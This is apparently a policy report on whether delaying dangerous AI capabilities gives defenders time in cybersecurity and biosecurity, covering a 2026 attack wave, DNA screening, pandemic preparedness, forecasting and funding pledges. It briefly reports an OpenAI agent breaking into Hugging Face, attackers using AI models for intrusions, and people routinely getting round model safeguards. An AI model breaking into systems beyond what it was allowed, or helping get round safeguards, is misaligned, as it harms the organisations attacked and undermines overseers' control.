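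He also found that Claude overrated the severity of flaws. It rated 91.5% of one group high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 patches, but its detailed list showed 202. VulnCheck sells information about software flaws, so it competes to some extent with Anthropic, but anyone can repeat the count.

Garrity goes too far in doubting Anthropic's claim that 91% of checked findings are genuine. He notes that the list contained more withdrawn or duplicate findings than fixed ones. But the 247 withdrawn or duplicate findings were only 9% of the list, and maintainers had not yet settled most of the rest.

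The backlog has causes that predate AI. *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (Schneier, 2026) presents an article by Melissa Hathaway, who blames software companies for putting fast release ahead of secure design for decades. Mythos Preview exposed the vulnerabilities that had built up as a result, and five months was unlikely to be enough time to fix them all.

### Black October

Companies were issuing far more patches by the autumn. Microsoft fixed more than 600 flaws in July, a record at the time (Axios, *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook*, 2026). In October it fixed 1,413, including one that attackers were already using (Kovacs, *Microsoft Patches Record 1,413 Vulnerabilities, Including Exploited Windows Zero-Day*, 2026). More patches close more holes, but they also give every customer more to test and install.

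The most serious disclosure, on 21 October, concerned two flaws in PHP, which about 70% of websites use. An attacker needed no password to exploit them. Sabin (2026) reports in *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code* that an OpenAI model helped researchers find one of them. Both had gone unnoticed for more than a decade, partly because exploiting them took an exceptionally complex series of steps.

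Despite the early leak, the PHP developers released patches the same day. Governments and companies took websites offline while they installed the patches, and some Wikipedia services went down too. OpenAI said that, to its knowledge, AI had found the flaws before attackers did. A day later, Scribner (2026) wrote in *Black October* that many organisations had so far avoided serious harm.

That lead lasted less than a week. On 21 October the US cybersecurity agency CISA had seen no attacks using the flaws. By 26 October it had confirmed some, and it gave civilian federal agencies three days to fix their systems (dates from Lake (2026), *‘The assertion that the AI is an autonomous being is insane’*). Two days later, *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) described attacks in four countries by hackers linked to China, who had compromised 24 firewalls.

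In another case, attackers used AI directly. They stole credentials belonging to ConnectWise Cloud Backup and used them to try to enter the Microsoft accounts of more than 2,250 organisations, at up to 2,900 attempts a minute. Microsoft attributed the attack to a Chinese group that uses ARTEX, an AI system built for testing security. The security firm Huntress found at least 162 compromised accounts among its customers alone, according to a German blog, Grams IT's *Black October 2026* (2026). Requiring a second proof of identity at login did not stop the attackers, because they logged in as the backup software rather than as a person. They got in through a backup service, although backups are among the general protections that supporters of resilience recommend most often.

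AI did not cause every incident that people included in Black October. In one, an Indian company made an ordinary human mistake by issuing eight security certificates with keys weak enough for outsiders to work out.

#### How many more attacks there were

Christian Grams, who writes the German blog, compared the October figures with earlier months and concluded that the number of flaws was exceptional but the amount of exploitation was not. He published this on 24 October, two days before CISA confirmed attacks on PHP, so he may have judged too early.

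Later figures suggest a real increase. Reuters surveyed 16 companies that respond to cyberattacks, sell security technology or insure against attacks, and most reported a sharp rise in October, often of 30% to 100% (*Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge*, Claims Journal, 2026). Cisco's incidents were more than double its average for the year, and Kroll's were up 72% on the previous October. But Sophos and Huntress saw no increase over a year earlier, and Rapid7 handled 41% more incidents while the number of severe ones stayed level.

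Some of these figures are counts of requests for help, which also rise when people are frightened. GuidePoint Security reported five times as many calls from regular customers, and the cloud security company Wiz three times as many requests to investigate suspected breaches. The 16 companies surveyed also benefit when customers worry about hacking. Still, most of them reported increases, and those that counted confirmed incidents usually saw them rise too. A substantial increase in ordinary break-ins seems likely, but the evidence for an increase in the worst ones is weaker. Very large losses did occur, such as the $6 billion theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance on 29 October.

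Experts told Reuters that freely available AI agents had made hackers much more effective. The incident counts can't confirm this because they don't show which tools the attackers used or whether those tools ran on an open-weight model. The wave of incidents came soon after the release of GLM-5.3's weights, which is consistent with the fear that open models would cause it. But researchers found the month's most alarming flaws using a closed model.

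#### Strain on responders

The wave exceeded what responders could handle, whatever its exact size. On 29 October the Israeli company Sygnia turned away as many victims as it had turned away between January and June. One American company agreed to pay a ransom, but the criminals were too busy to collect it.

Palo Alto Networks needed teams of 5 to 20 people for investigations that one consultant could once manage, and its subcontractors had no spare capacity either. Samantha Lewis and her team at the security company Armadin spent days sorting through hundreds of supposed exploits, many of which didn't work. *The humans burning out on AI's cyber frontlines* (Sabin, 2026) reports that some defenders expect the pressure to last 12 to 18 months. Defenders couldn't have trained many more investigators during an extra month or two of restricted access, because the job takes years of experience.

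#### Lambert's reconsideration

Before the wave, Nathan Lambert wrote that opponents of open weights had expected open models to cripple computer infrastructure, but that little had changed a month after GLM-5.3's release. At the end of October, he revisited what they had said. He still thought predictions of "an actual disaster" were exaggerated, but accepted that predictions of chaos were closer to what had happened. So far, the chaos had mostly affected companies that run large digital services.

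Lambert took the strain on responders as a sign that the system was working, because people were hurrying to fix the internet. He expects the number of known flaws to keep rising steeply for a long time before it levels off. His view of the strain is reasonable for the PHP patches, but it is harder to apply to the victims Sygnia turned away, who had already lost control of their systems and couldn't get help.

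His change of mind doesn't settle the main dispute. Two months is too short to show that open weights are safe, and a rise in attacks doesn't show that restricting the weights would have prevented those attacks. He still believes open models provide balance, because defenders outside a company's chosen group can use them too.

### Where defence worked and whom it missed

Defenders were better at finding and fixing the PHP flaws than at getting the patch installed. Researchers found the flaws before attackers did, and the developers had a patch ready. Large organisations could install it within hours or switch off their sites. But a small business may not know that its website uses PHP, and may depend on a hosting company to install the patch. Within a few days, attackers had reached some of the unpatched sites.

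Installing patches faster isn't always better. Grams argues that Microsoft's updates had become so faulty under pressure that rushing them onto Windows machines was a mistake. An administrator then has to choose between leaving a known flaw that someone might exploit and installing an update that might break the system immediately.

Project Glasswing sensibly began with software that many people depend on, since one repair to an operating system can protect hundreds of millions of them. Small organisations benefited only if the repairs reached them, and the repairs did not fix their badly configured networks or lack of security staff. When the attacks came, organisations without a standing contract with a response company probably had the most trouble finding help, since firms like Sygnia had stopped taking new business.

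After six months of work, some of the world's richest companies still hadn't removed two critical flaws from one of the internet's most widely used programming languages. Nobody knows how many similar flaws remain. The head start reduced the damage from the capabilities that spread in September, perhaps by a lot in browsers and operating systems, but the defences were unfinished when it ended.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

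Biological defences act at different stages of an attack, and the first is screening DNA orders. Laboratories routinely buy DNA from companies that make it to order. Those that screen orders compare each requested sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins, and check that the customer has a legitimate reason for the order. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, lists such screening as a priority for biological security. It also reports that models have surpassed PhD-level experts on some tests of knowledge relevant to biological and chemical weapons, and that people can consistently get round the models' safeguards.

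The leading manufacturers of synthetic DNA began screening orders voluntarily in 2009. In 2024 the US government told researchers with federal funding to buy only from companies that screen. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to replace that policy within 90 days, but they missed the deadline. Britain has issued voluntary guidance. The European Commission proposed binding rules in December 2025, as part of a larger biotechnology law. If that law moves as slowly as the EU's AI Act, which took more than three years from proposal to entry into force, the rules won't apply until about 2029.

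Technical fixes can be much quicker. In 2025 Microsoft researchers showed that AI tools could redesign toxins on a computer so that screening software often failed to recognise them. The software's makers patched it, and the improved versions caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work. But a patch helps only at companies that screen, and unless the law requires screening, a customer refused by one company can look for another that doesn't screen.

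### Finding an outbreak early

Disease surveillance limits the damage after an attack by giving people more time to respond. Doctors usually notice a new disease only after several patients have unusual symptoms, and by then it may have spread widely. Testing sewage can detect an infection earlier, including in people who never see a doctor.

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention started its national wastewater programme in September 2020. The programme had emergency money during a pandemic, and about four years later it covered roughly 40% of the population. The administration then proposed cutting the programme's annual budget from about $125 million to $25 million for 2026.

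Most of this testing looks for pathogens already on a list, and an engineered one might not be on it. Laboratories can instead read all the genetic material in a sample and look for unfamiliar sequences that are becoming more common. Several countries have piloted this method, but it costs more and no country uses it nationwide. Expanding a pilot to national coverage would probably take years, judging by the ordinary wastewater programme.

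### Protective equipment

Respirators, close-fitting masks that filter out fine particles, work against airborne diseases that nobody has identified yet. They are therefore one of the few biological defences a government can finish preparing before it knows what the attack will be.

The American record shows how easily preparation can lapse. In the 2009 swine flu pandemic, the government handed out about 85 million respirators from its reserves. It never replaced most of them, although it had more than a decade to do so before Covid-19 arrived. Officials then estimated that the stockpile held about 1% of the masks a severe pandemic would require.

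Factories can't make up such a shortage quickly. 3M, one of the largest respirator manufacturers, doubled its output in the first months of 2020 and expected to need about another year to double it again. Stockpiles also have to be renewed. Manufacturers commonly rate respirators for about five years, so many of those that governments bought in 2020 and 2021 had reached the end of their rated life by 2026.

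### Vaccines and treatments

Scientists published the genetic sequence of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and Moderna had designed a vaccine within days. Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine, from Pfizer and BioNTech, in early December. Trials and manufacturing took up nearly all of those eleven months. Paxlovid, an effective antiviral pill, took almost two years to reach American patients.

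The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international fund for vaccine development, wants to cut the time from sequencing a virus to having a vaccine to 100 days. That would require prototype vaccines for each major family of viruses, trial sites on standby and factories that can switch products. No one has yet developed a vaccine that quickly for a new disease. In August 2025, the US health department cancelled 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million, although mRNA vaccines are the fastest type to design.

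A vaccine also has to reach people, just as a patch has to reach computers. At the end of 2021, a year after the first authorisation of a COVID-19 vaccine, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose.

### What the same delay is worth in each field

Suppose a policy delays the spread of a dangerous capability by five months, about as long as software defenders had in 2026. The table compares those five months with how long each defence has taken in practice.

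| Defence | Time it has taken | What five more months could add |
|---|---|---|
| Writing one open-source patch | About two weeks after the report | Several patches per project |
| Installing patches everywhere | Months or years on many systems | Protection for organisations that update regularly |
| Compulsory DNA screening | Voluntary since 2009, with no general US law by the end of 2025 | One stage in passing a law |
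| National wastewater testing | About four years to cover 40% of Americans | Some extra sites |
| Respirators | About a year to double output | Part of a large order |
| Vaccine for a new virus | Eleven months for Covid-19 | Better factories and trial plans, but no vaccine for an unknown virus |

In software, five months ought to be enough for much of the work. By November, Anthropic had reported an average of seven or eight flaws to each open-source project. If each flaw took two weeks to fix, a project fixing them one at a time would finish in about 15 weeks. Most projects were far from finishing, which suggests that the shortage of maintainers mattered more than the shortage of time. Paying for maintainers would make each month of delay more useful.

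A five-month delay helps less in biology than in software security because it covers only a small part of most of these projects. It would still matter if a factory were nearly ready or a law nearly passed. A three-year delay would help far more, and it may be more feasible in biology than in hacking because fewer customers need the restricted help. Several companies had already added safeguards against biological misuse to new models in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. But a government that neglected its mask reserves for eleven years could also fail to use a three-year delay.

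Biological defences have one advantage over software patches, which is that they can protect against new threats. A patch fixes a single flaw, and next month's model may find another in the same program. A respirator or clean-air system bought this year should, until it wears out, still work against a pathogen designed next year.

### Whether AI favours attackers or defenders

In software, AI currently seems to help attackers more than defenders, at least against organisations that are slow to update. Junfeng Yang, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told Lake that AI had made old flaws easier to find and exploit but hadn't sped up defence. Michael Leland of the security company Island said that the time between defenders learning of a vulnerability and facing a working attack was "rapidly closing". A patch can increase the risk for people who don't install it, because attackers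 can study the changes to find the flaw.

Yang thinks the imbalance could be temporary. AI might eventually install patches automatically without interrupting service. Saxe argues that defenders can also check their code before they release it. Anthropic hopes for a permanent defensive advantage for these reasons. That advantage would depend on programmers finding flaws faster than they write new ones, and on someone replacing the old, hard-to-update equipment in water plants and hospitals.

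In biology, an attacker still has to do physical work that a model can't do, such as obtaining materials and handling them without an accident. If AI mainly supplies missing expertise, it removes one obstacle and leaves the others, which screening and policing can make harder to overcome.

Once released, a contagious disease spreads without further effort by the attacker, and defenders can't update every human immune system as they would software. AI can help to design vaccines and drugs, but design took only days of the eleven months needed to develop a COVID-19 vaccine in 2020. Trials have to run long enough to show that a vaccine is safe and works, and factories have to make billions of doses. AI may therefore help attackers with their hardest step while helping vaccine makers with a step that is already quick. This imbalance is smaller for defences that don't depend on identifying the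 pathogen, such as masks, because a virus still has to get through them even if the attacker has a better AI model.

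## Whether forecasts give enough warning

A delay of a few months is too short to finish most defences, so defenders need to start earlier. They can do that only if someone forecasts the danger. Better forecasting is therefore a policy goal in its own right, and unlike restrictions, it doesn't take a useful tool away from anyone. But a wrong forecast can waste money and make people ignore the next one.

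A forecaster might predict when a dangerous capability will first exist, when anyone will be able to download it, or whether somebody will use it in an attack. The four main forecasting methods suit different predictions.

| Method | What a defender can learn | Typical warning | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending capability trends | When models may manage harder tasks | Months or years before any model can | Sudden jumps |
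| Testing unreleased frontier models | What one particular model can do | Weeks or months before release | The model already exists |
| Adding the frontier lag | When a closed model's abilities may become free to download | Four to seven months for hacking | Depends on companies continuing to publish weights |
| Polling experts or trained forecasters | How likely an attack is, or how much a policy would help | Years | Poor record on the speed of AI progress |

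### Trends, tests and lags

AISI tracks the length of the hacking tasks that a model can finish by itself with 80% reliability. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. Tasks eight times as long as the best model can finish are three doublings away. A defender worried about such tasks would have 24 months to prepare at the older rate and about 14 at the newer one.

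Testing a model before release gives much more specific evidence. AISI let each model use up to 100 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) per attempt on its simulated networks, and results were still improving at that limit. A patient attacker with more money could therefore get better results than AISI did.

Defenders can use the frontier lag to forecast from tests of a closed model when open models will have similar capabilities. In July, AISI estimated the lag at four to seven months, and two releases since then roughly fit that estimate. Mythos Preview was announced in April, which gives a window of August to November, and GLM-5.3's weights came out within it. Claude Mythos 5 appeared in June, which gives a window of October to January, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out in November. AISI concludes that the gap has "broadly held". These two results are encouraging,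 but a Chinese rule against publishing weights could suddenly make the estimate useless.

### What uplift trials have found

For biology, the most direct evidence comes from uplift trials, in which one group does a task with an AI model and a comparison group does it without one.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which 153 novices attempted harmless tasks in a real laboratory between June and August 2025. Together, the tasks resembled the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. About 5.2% of the AI group completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the others, so the models made no detectable difference to the main result.

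The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. In cell culture, for example, 69% succeeded, against 55% of the comparison group. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have slightly reduced the chance of success or greatly increased it.

Written exercises have produced more alarming results. In a small trial in 2025, Anthropic gave people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had Claude Opus 4 scored 63%. Writing a plan is much easier than carrying it out, so the laboratory trial is probably the better guide to what a novice could have done in mid-2025. It provides little evidence about the models of late 2026, or about people who already have laboratory training.

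### How accurate AI forecasts have been

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, ran a tournament in 2022 with 80 experts on various global risks and 89 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. In 2025 it scored the predictions that had come due and found that both groups had badly underestimated AI progress.

The clearest case of AI progressing faster than forecast was a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems reached in July 2025. The superforecasters' median forecast was 2035, and the experts' was 2030. Across the four questions about AI tests, including this one, the superforecasters had given the outcomes that occurred an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%.

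The institute found a similar error in biology. In a separate study published in 2025, it asked 46 experts and 22 superforecasters when an AI model would match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Most of the experts expected this to happen after 2030. The institute and SecureBio then found that OpenAI's o3 had already done it in April 2025.

A defender could respond by assuming that capabilities will arrive earlier than polls predict. That is sensible for now, but the evidence that polls predict late dates comes from a handful of questions, most of them from before ChatGPT appeared, and forecasters embarrassed by one error may overcorrect by predicting dates that are too early.

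Polls are more useful for questions that nobody can test. The same experts put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% once a model matched the virologists. They thought compulsory DNA screening and stronger safeguards on models would together bring it back down to about 0.4%. These estimates might be far off, but they give a government a reason to introduce screening before anyone attempts an attack.

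### A forecast that a hospital can use

Martin reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) thinks it "likely" that open-weight models will match today's frontier closed models in 2027. In British intelligence assessments, "likely" means a probability of roughly 55% to 75%. According to NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, the centre's analysts combine classified intelligence with industry, academic and public sources, so they may know about developments that published tests miss.

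This forecast is useful because it gives a date, a probability and a capability that AISI has already measured. Today's most capable closed models include GPT-6.2 Astra, which broke into AISI's hardest test network. A hospital can ask what would happen if a criminal group had the same model with no safeguards.

The NCSC also publishes much broader warnings. In 2025 its analysts judged it "highly likely" that the spread of AI tools would let more states and groups break into computers. That forecast has held up well, but it would have been hard to prove wrong. On 3 November 2026 the centre said Britain should prepare for an AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years, and that China was probably best equipped to carry one out (The Straits Times' *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* (2026)). NCSC's *Cyber chief* adds that years of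 "tech on the cheap" have left organisations exposed. A minister could use this warning to argue for a bigger budget, but it is too general to help a water company decide what to do first.

Managers can use the forecast about open weights to plan backwards from a date. AISI's figure for the lag suggests that a model like GPT-6.2 Astra could be free to download as early as March 2027. Before then, a hospital could put a copy of its records offline, practise restoring them, rehearse a day of working on paper and sign a contract with an incident response firm. Firms were turning new victims away in October, so the hospital should sign that contract before it is attacked. Dividing the network and replacing machines that no longer receive updates would take longer, and could go into the budget for the year starting in April. A water company could disconnect equipment that doesn't need remote access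 and check that its staff can still run the plant by hand.

To act on a forecast of a capability, a hospital also has to estimate how likely criminals are to attack it. Suppose that dividing the hospital's network costs £200,000 and would stop half of all serious attacks, each of which would cost £5 million. Suppose the chance of a serious attack is 5% a year now and would be 10% once the new model is available. Dividing the network then saves an expected £125,000 a year without the model and £250,000 with it. If there is a 65% chance that the model arrives, the expected saving in one year is about £206,000, slightly more than the cost.

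With these invented figures, the work would pay for itself in less than two years even if the model never came. The hospital doesn't need to trust the forecast much, because the forecast mainly affects how soon to do the work.

### Jumps, better tools and false alarms

Trend forecasts failed seriously in the spring of 2026. Epoch AI's central estimate is that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the earlier trend in building exploits. A defender who relied on that trend in March would have expected a closed model with this skill in about November. By then, GLM-5.3 had been available for anyone to download for roughly two months, because the error in the trend was longer than the frontier lag.

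Forecasters can partly allow for jumps in capability by giving an early date as well as the most likely one. For a defence that takes years to build, such as a national respirator reserve, a government would be wise to plan for the early date. It can wait for better evidence before fixing a flaw that engineers could repair in two weeks.

People also learn to get more out of models that already exist. Lawfare describes a report by OALABS Research, which obtained the working files of a hacker who used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. The attacks were only partly automated, and both models came out before Mythos Preview. A forecaster watching for the first model to complete an attack alone would have missed the harm a person could do with a weaker one.

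False alarms are harder to identify than they seem. In 2019 OpenAI withheld its full GPT-2 model for fear of misuse, then released it nine months later, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. That warning looks exaggerated now. Epoch AI reports that some people dismissed the warnings about Mythos Preview in the same way, because GPT-5.5 scored about as well on many hacking tests and its launch caused no catastrophe. But GPT-5.5 was a closed model, and a few weeks without a catastrophe are little evidence of what will happen once open models catch up. Attacks rose that autumn, which made the dismissal look premature, although nobody has shown that open models caused the rise.

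A warning can also look false because people acted on it. If Mozilla's repairs to Firefox prevented an attack, nobody will see that attack. Forecasters should say in advance what would prove them wrong, such as open-weight models still failing on AISI's hardest network at the end of 2027. Operators could then check the forecasters' record before deciding how seriously to take the next warning.

### What companies know and don't publish

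A company can watch a capability develop for months before outsiders hear of it. The best recent outside examination of such a company is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over 11 weeks, METR's staff examined internal data on models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's staff still lacked unrestricted access to unreleased models.

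METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the main calculation, which uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, gives a factor of 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data give factors from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowers the figure to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to standard tests.

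A capability that was a year away at the old rate would now be a little over six months away at 1.9 times that rate, between eight and nine months away at 1.4 times, and about four months away at 2.9 times. A forecast based on the old trend would overestimate the time left in all three cases. However, METR's figure is for tasks with clear answers and may not apply to hacking or biology.

METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI's help with research. It is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the change, and it found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) says that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, though he acknowledges that the estimates may be wrong or a bottleneck may appear.

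Outsiders can't judge these conclusions properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other AI developers, which is a plausible reason. METR was still free to state its main conclusions and describe what was missing. But METR also says that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, which makes it more important for someone else to see it.

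Anthropic gave the public a more reassuring account than its private evidence supported. In August, it wrote publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that, in a private version, Anthropic called it plausible that the overall effect exceeded 2. Its central estimate was just below 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. Readers of the public version could not have known that the figure was so close to 2.

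### Whether to wait for better evidence

In a 2025 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that governments should make reducing uncertainty a policy goal. They say people disagree too deeply about AI for a government to weigh the costs and benefits of drastic measures, and that estimates of the chance of catastrophe are too unreliable to guide policy. They want governments to fund research on risks, monitor how people use AI and how it fails, and tell researchers what kinds of evidence would help officials decide. One useful kind is evidence of marginal risk, the danger a model adds beyond what people could already do without it.

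Uplift trials measure that, and the laboratory trial is a good argument for their approach. A government that had seen only the written exercise might have concluded that any model as good as Claude Opus 4 would let novices make pathogens. The laboratory trial's main result showed no sign of this. Better evidence can prevent a restriction that would burden honest researchers for little benefit.

Evidence also takes time to collect, and the capability keeps spreading in the meantime, so waiting for proof can use up the whole adaptation buffer. The laboratory trial ended in August 2025, and its results came out in February 2026. By then, open models had probably caught up with the trial's models in general ability. If the trial had found a large effect, the results might have come too late to keep that capability out of open models.

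This objection applies mainly to measures that a government can take only once, such as blocking the release of weights. It applies less to Kapoor and Narayanan's programme, which would build general defences without waiting for proof of a particular danger. A government can reasonably ask for little evidence before buying respirators and much more before licensing every new model. The decision is hardest when a model might help someone cause harm with a pathogen, because an official who waits for a trial is in effect allowing the release.

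### Thresholds that release money or duties

Officials can shorten the wait by deciding in advance how much evidence they need before acting. They can set a threshold, such as a test score, and commit to a particular action when a model reaches it.

Disaster relief agencies already act on forecasts. In July 2020 the United Nations had money ready for floods in Bangladesh. A forecast of severe flooding about ten days ahead started the preparations, a second forecast about five days ahead set off the response, and about $5.2 million was available before the water peaked. The World Bank's pandemic insurance, launched in 2017, worked much less well because it paid only after harm had happened. Its rules required a certain number of deaths and a wait of 12 weeks from the start of the outbreak, so it paid out about $196 million for Covid-19 in April 2020, after the virus had spread around the world.

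For hacking, a government could tie the money to test results from closed models, which give the earlier signal. The health ministry would release funds for backups and response contracts the first time a closed model broke into AISI's hardest network. Duties on hospitals and utilities, such as installing critical patches within a few days, would begin four months later, which is the short end of the frontier lag. Officials could postpone these duties if new tests showed that open models had fallen further behind. Under this rule, the results from GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra would have triggered the release of the money at the end of 2026.

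Following the rule would sometimes mean spending money on a danger that never arrived, so the rule suits work that is useful anyway. It would also need new tests as models improved, because a test that every model passes can't distinguish a new danger from an old one.

AI companies have set their own thresholds, and Anthropic's experience shows that the result depends heavily on who does the measuring. One of its thresholds concerns AI speeding up AI research. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey with a small sample and imprecise questions. In November, METR agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe but thought they might already have crossed the early warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).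 Five days later, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

Anthropic deserves some credit for acting on an expectation, which is the purpose of an early warning. But it also set the threshold, collected the evidence and decided when the threshold had been crossed. If crossing a threshold released public money or imposed duties on hospitals, an independent body would have to make that decision, with access to the evidence METR wasn't allowed to publish.

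## Whether delay and preparation compete

When a forecast comes early enough, a government can try to delay the danger longer, prepare for it faster, or do both. Money and capable officials are limited, so it matters how much each measure achieves alone and how much it adds to the other.

### A control that may fail and a programme that works

Suppose a forecast gives six months' warning before a dangerous capability becomes widely available, and defences take 12 months to prepare. Society is then exposed for six months. The government is considering two measures. A control on access would add four months to the buffer, but it fails half the time, for instance because a foreign company publishes an equivalent model. A programme that pays for extra engineers would reliably cut preparation from 12 months to nine.

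| What the government does | Possible exposure | Expected exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 6 months | 6 months |
| Control only | 2 or 6 months, equally likely | 4 months |
| Programme only | 3 months | 3 months |
| Both | None or 3 months, equally likely | 1.5 months |

With these invented numbers, a government that can afford only one measure should choose the programme. The control would have to work more than three-quarters of the time to be the better choice. The programme also rules out the worst outcome, the full six months of exposure that society would face if the control failed.

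The control is still worth adding. It cuts expected exposure by two months on its own and by 1.5 months alongside the programme. The reduction is slightly smaller with the programme because, when the control works, defenders finish a month before the capability spreads, so the last month of delay does not reduce exposure further.

If nobody prepares, the control only postpones the danger from month six to month ten, and society stays exposed indefinitely after that. The delay is still worthwhile because it gives society four more months without the danger.

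The table assumes that neither measure affects the other. If the control slowed preparation by more than two months, the expected exposure would be longer than with no control. If a company released its model three months earlier because the programme made that seem safe, the exposure would return to six months.

### What they compete for

Delay and preparation probably compete more for policymakers' attention than for public money. Running a licensing scheme costs a government little beyond salaries, since companies and their customers bear most of the burden, so scrapping it would pay to re-equip very few hospitals. But few officials understand both AI and infrastructure, and a legislature that spends a year arguing about licences may never get to hospital security.

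Some work serves both delay and preparation. A patch for widely used server software protects a hospital and also makes it harder to steal model weights from an AI company that runs the same software. Good defences also make it safer to rely on imperfect controls on the spread of capabilities, because less harm results when those controls fail.

*To defend against malicious AI* (Nouri, 2025) argues for such a combination. Nouri would keep chip controls and model safeguards, and add AI systems built for defence. For example, a system trained on a power grid's normal readings could notice an abnormal voltage before it damages equipment. He wants public support for small utilities, schools and local governments, which often lack the technical staff to install such systems. He also warns that these systems would need strong protection against hackers, because they would operate deep inside critical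 infrastructure and handle sensitive data.

Preparing for dangerous capabilities by developing AI for defence can undermine delay. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that this work may speed up AI for attack, since attackers can also use a tool that finds software flaws. It cites a study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it. Backups and respirators don't carry this risk, so a government trying to delay a capability has an extra reason to fund them first.

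### Restrictions that shut out defenders

Restricting a model also keeps it from most of the people who could use it for defence. The usual response is to give access only to vetted defenders. In May 2026, for instance, OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* announced wider access to GPT-Rosalind for vetted developers and US government partners who work on biodefence, public health and pandemic preparedness.

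Vetting suits biology better than software. Relatively few institutions develop vaccines or track epidemics, so a company could check most of them, but Project Glasswing reached only a small fraction of the people who defend software. A restriction on hacking skills therefore needs to slow attackers substantially to make up for the defenders it shuts out.

### Delays that remove the urgency

People may stop preparing once a danger seems to be under control. A delay that prevented every incident might also prevent spending on preparation, because funding often follows a visible incident. The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026) reports that the company made this commitment after its own agent broke into Hugging Face in July. One case is weak evidence, but it fits a familiar pattern in which governments refill stockpiles after an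 epidemic and neglect them later.

That is a poor reason to let the incidents happen, especially if one of them could be a pandemic. A government can create urgency in other ways, such as announcing when a restriction will end and publishing each month how much of the planned work is finished. A company could also make early access conditional on results, so a software firm that fixed none of the flaws it found would lose its place to another defender.

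### Resilience as an excuse for early release

A developer might argue that society is becoming resilient and can therefore cope with its new model now. Simons, Saeri and colleagues (2026) observe in *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* that technology companies already use the word "resilience" when promoting their philanthropy and opposing regulation. They acknowledge the objection that such talk makes the technology seem inevitable and leaves everyone else to adjust to it.

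In the hypothetical example, a release three months early would cancel everything the programme had gained. Taxpayers would have paid for the engineers, while the company gained three months of sales.

Only defences that are already working should count towards the case for releasing a model. A plan to divide a hospital's computer network next year doesn't make a release safer this year. Regulators could require a developer that relies on society's defences to show that they exist, and to help pay for them. This would keep a company from treating a government's plans as permission, though it wouldn't stop a developer in another country.

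### Pledges and payments

Announcements about funding for resilience combine cash, promises of cash and free use of a company's own products, which the table lists separately. The table includes some money for purposes other than resilience, because the largest donor's totals cover all its work.

| Who | Amount | Purpose | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | $25 billion | Several causes, including technical solutions to AI resilience | Pledge |
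| OpenAI Foundation | $1 billion | All its programmes | Approved during 2026, with hundreds of millions paid |
| OpenAI Foundation | About $41 million | All its programmes | Grants made in 2025 |
| OpenAI | $1 billion | Help for defenders of essential services | Pledge, largely in kind |
| Anthropic | Up to $100 million | Credits for Project Glasswing partners | Pledge in kind |
| UK AI Security Institute | Up to £4 million | Research projects on protecting societal systems | Awarded |
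| ARPA-H | More than $50 million | Automated repair of hospital software | Announced in 2024, programme under way |

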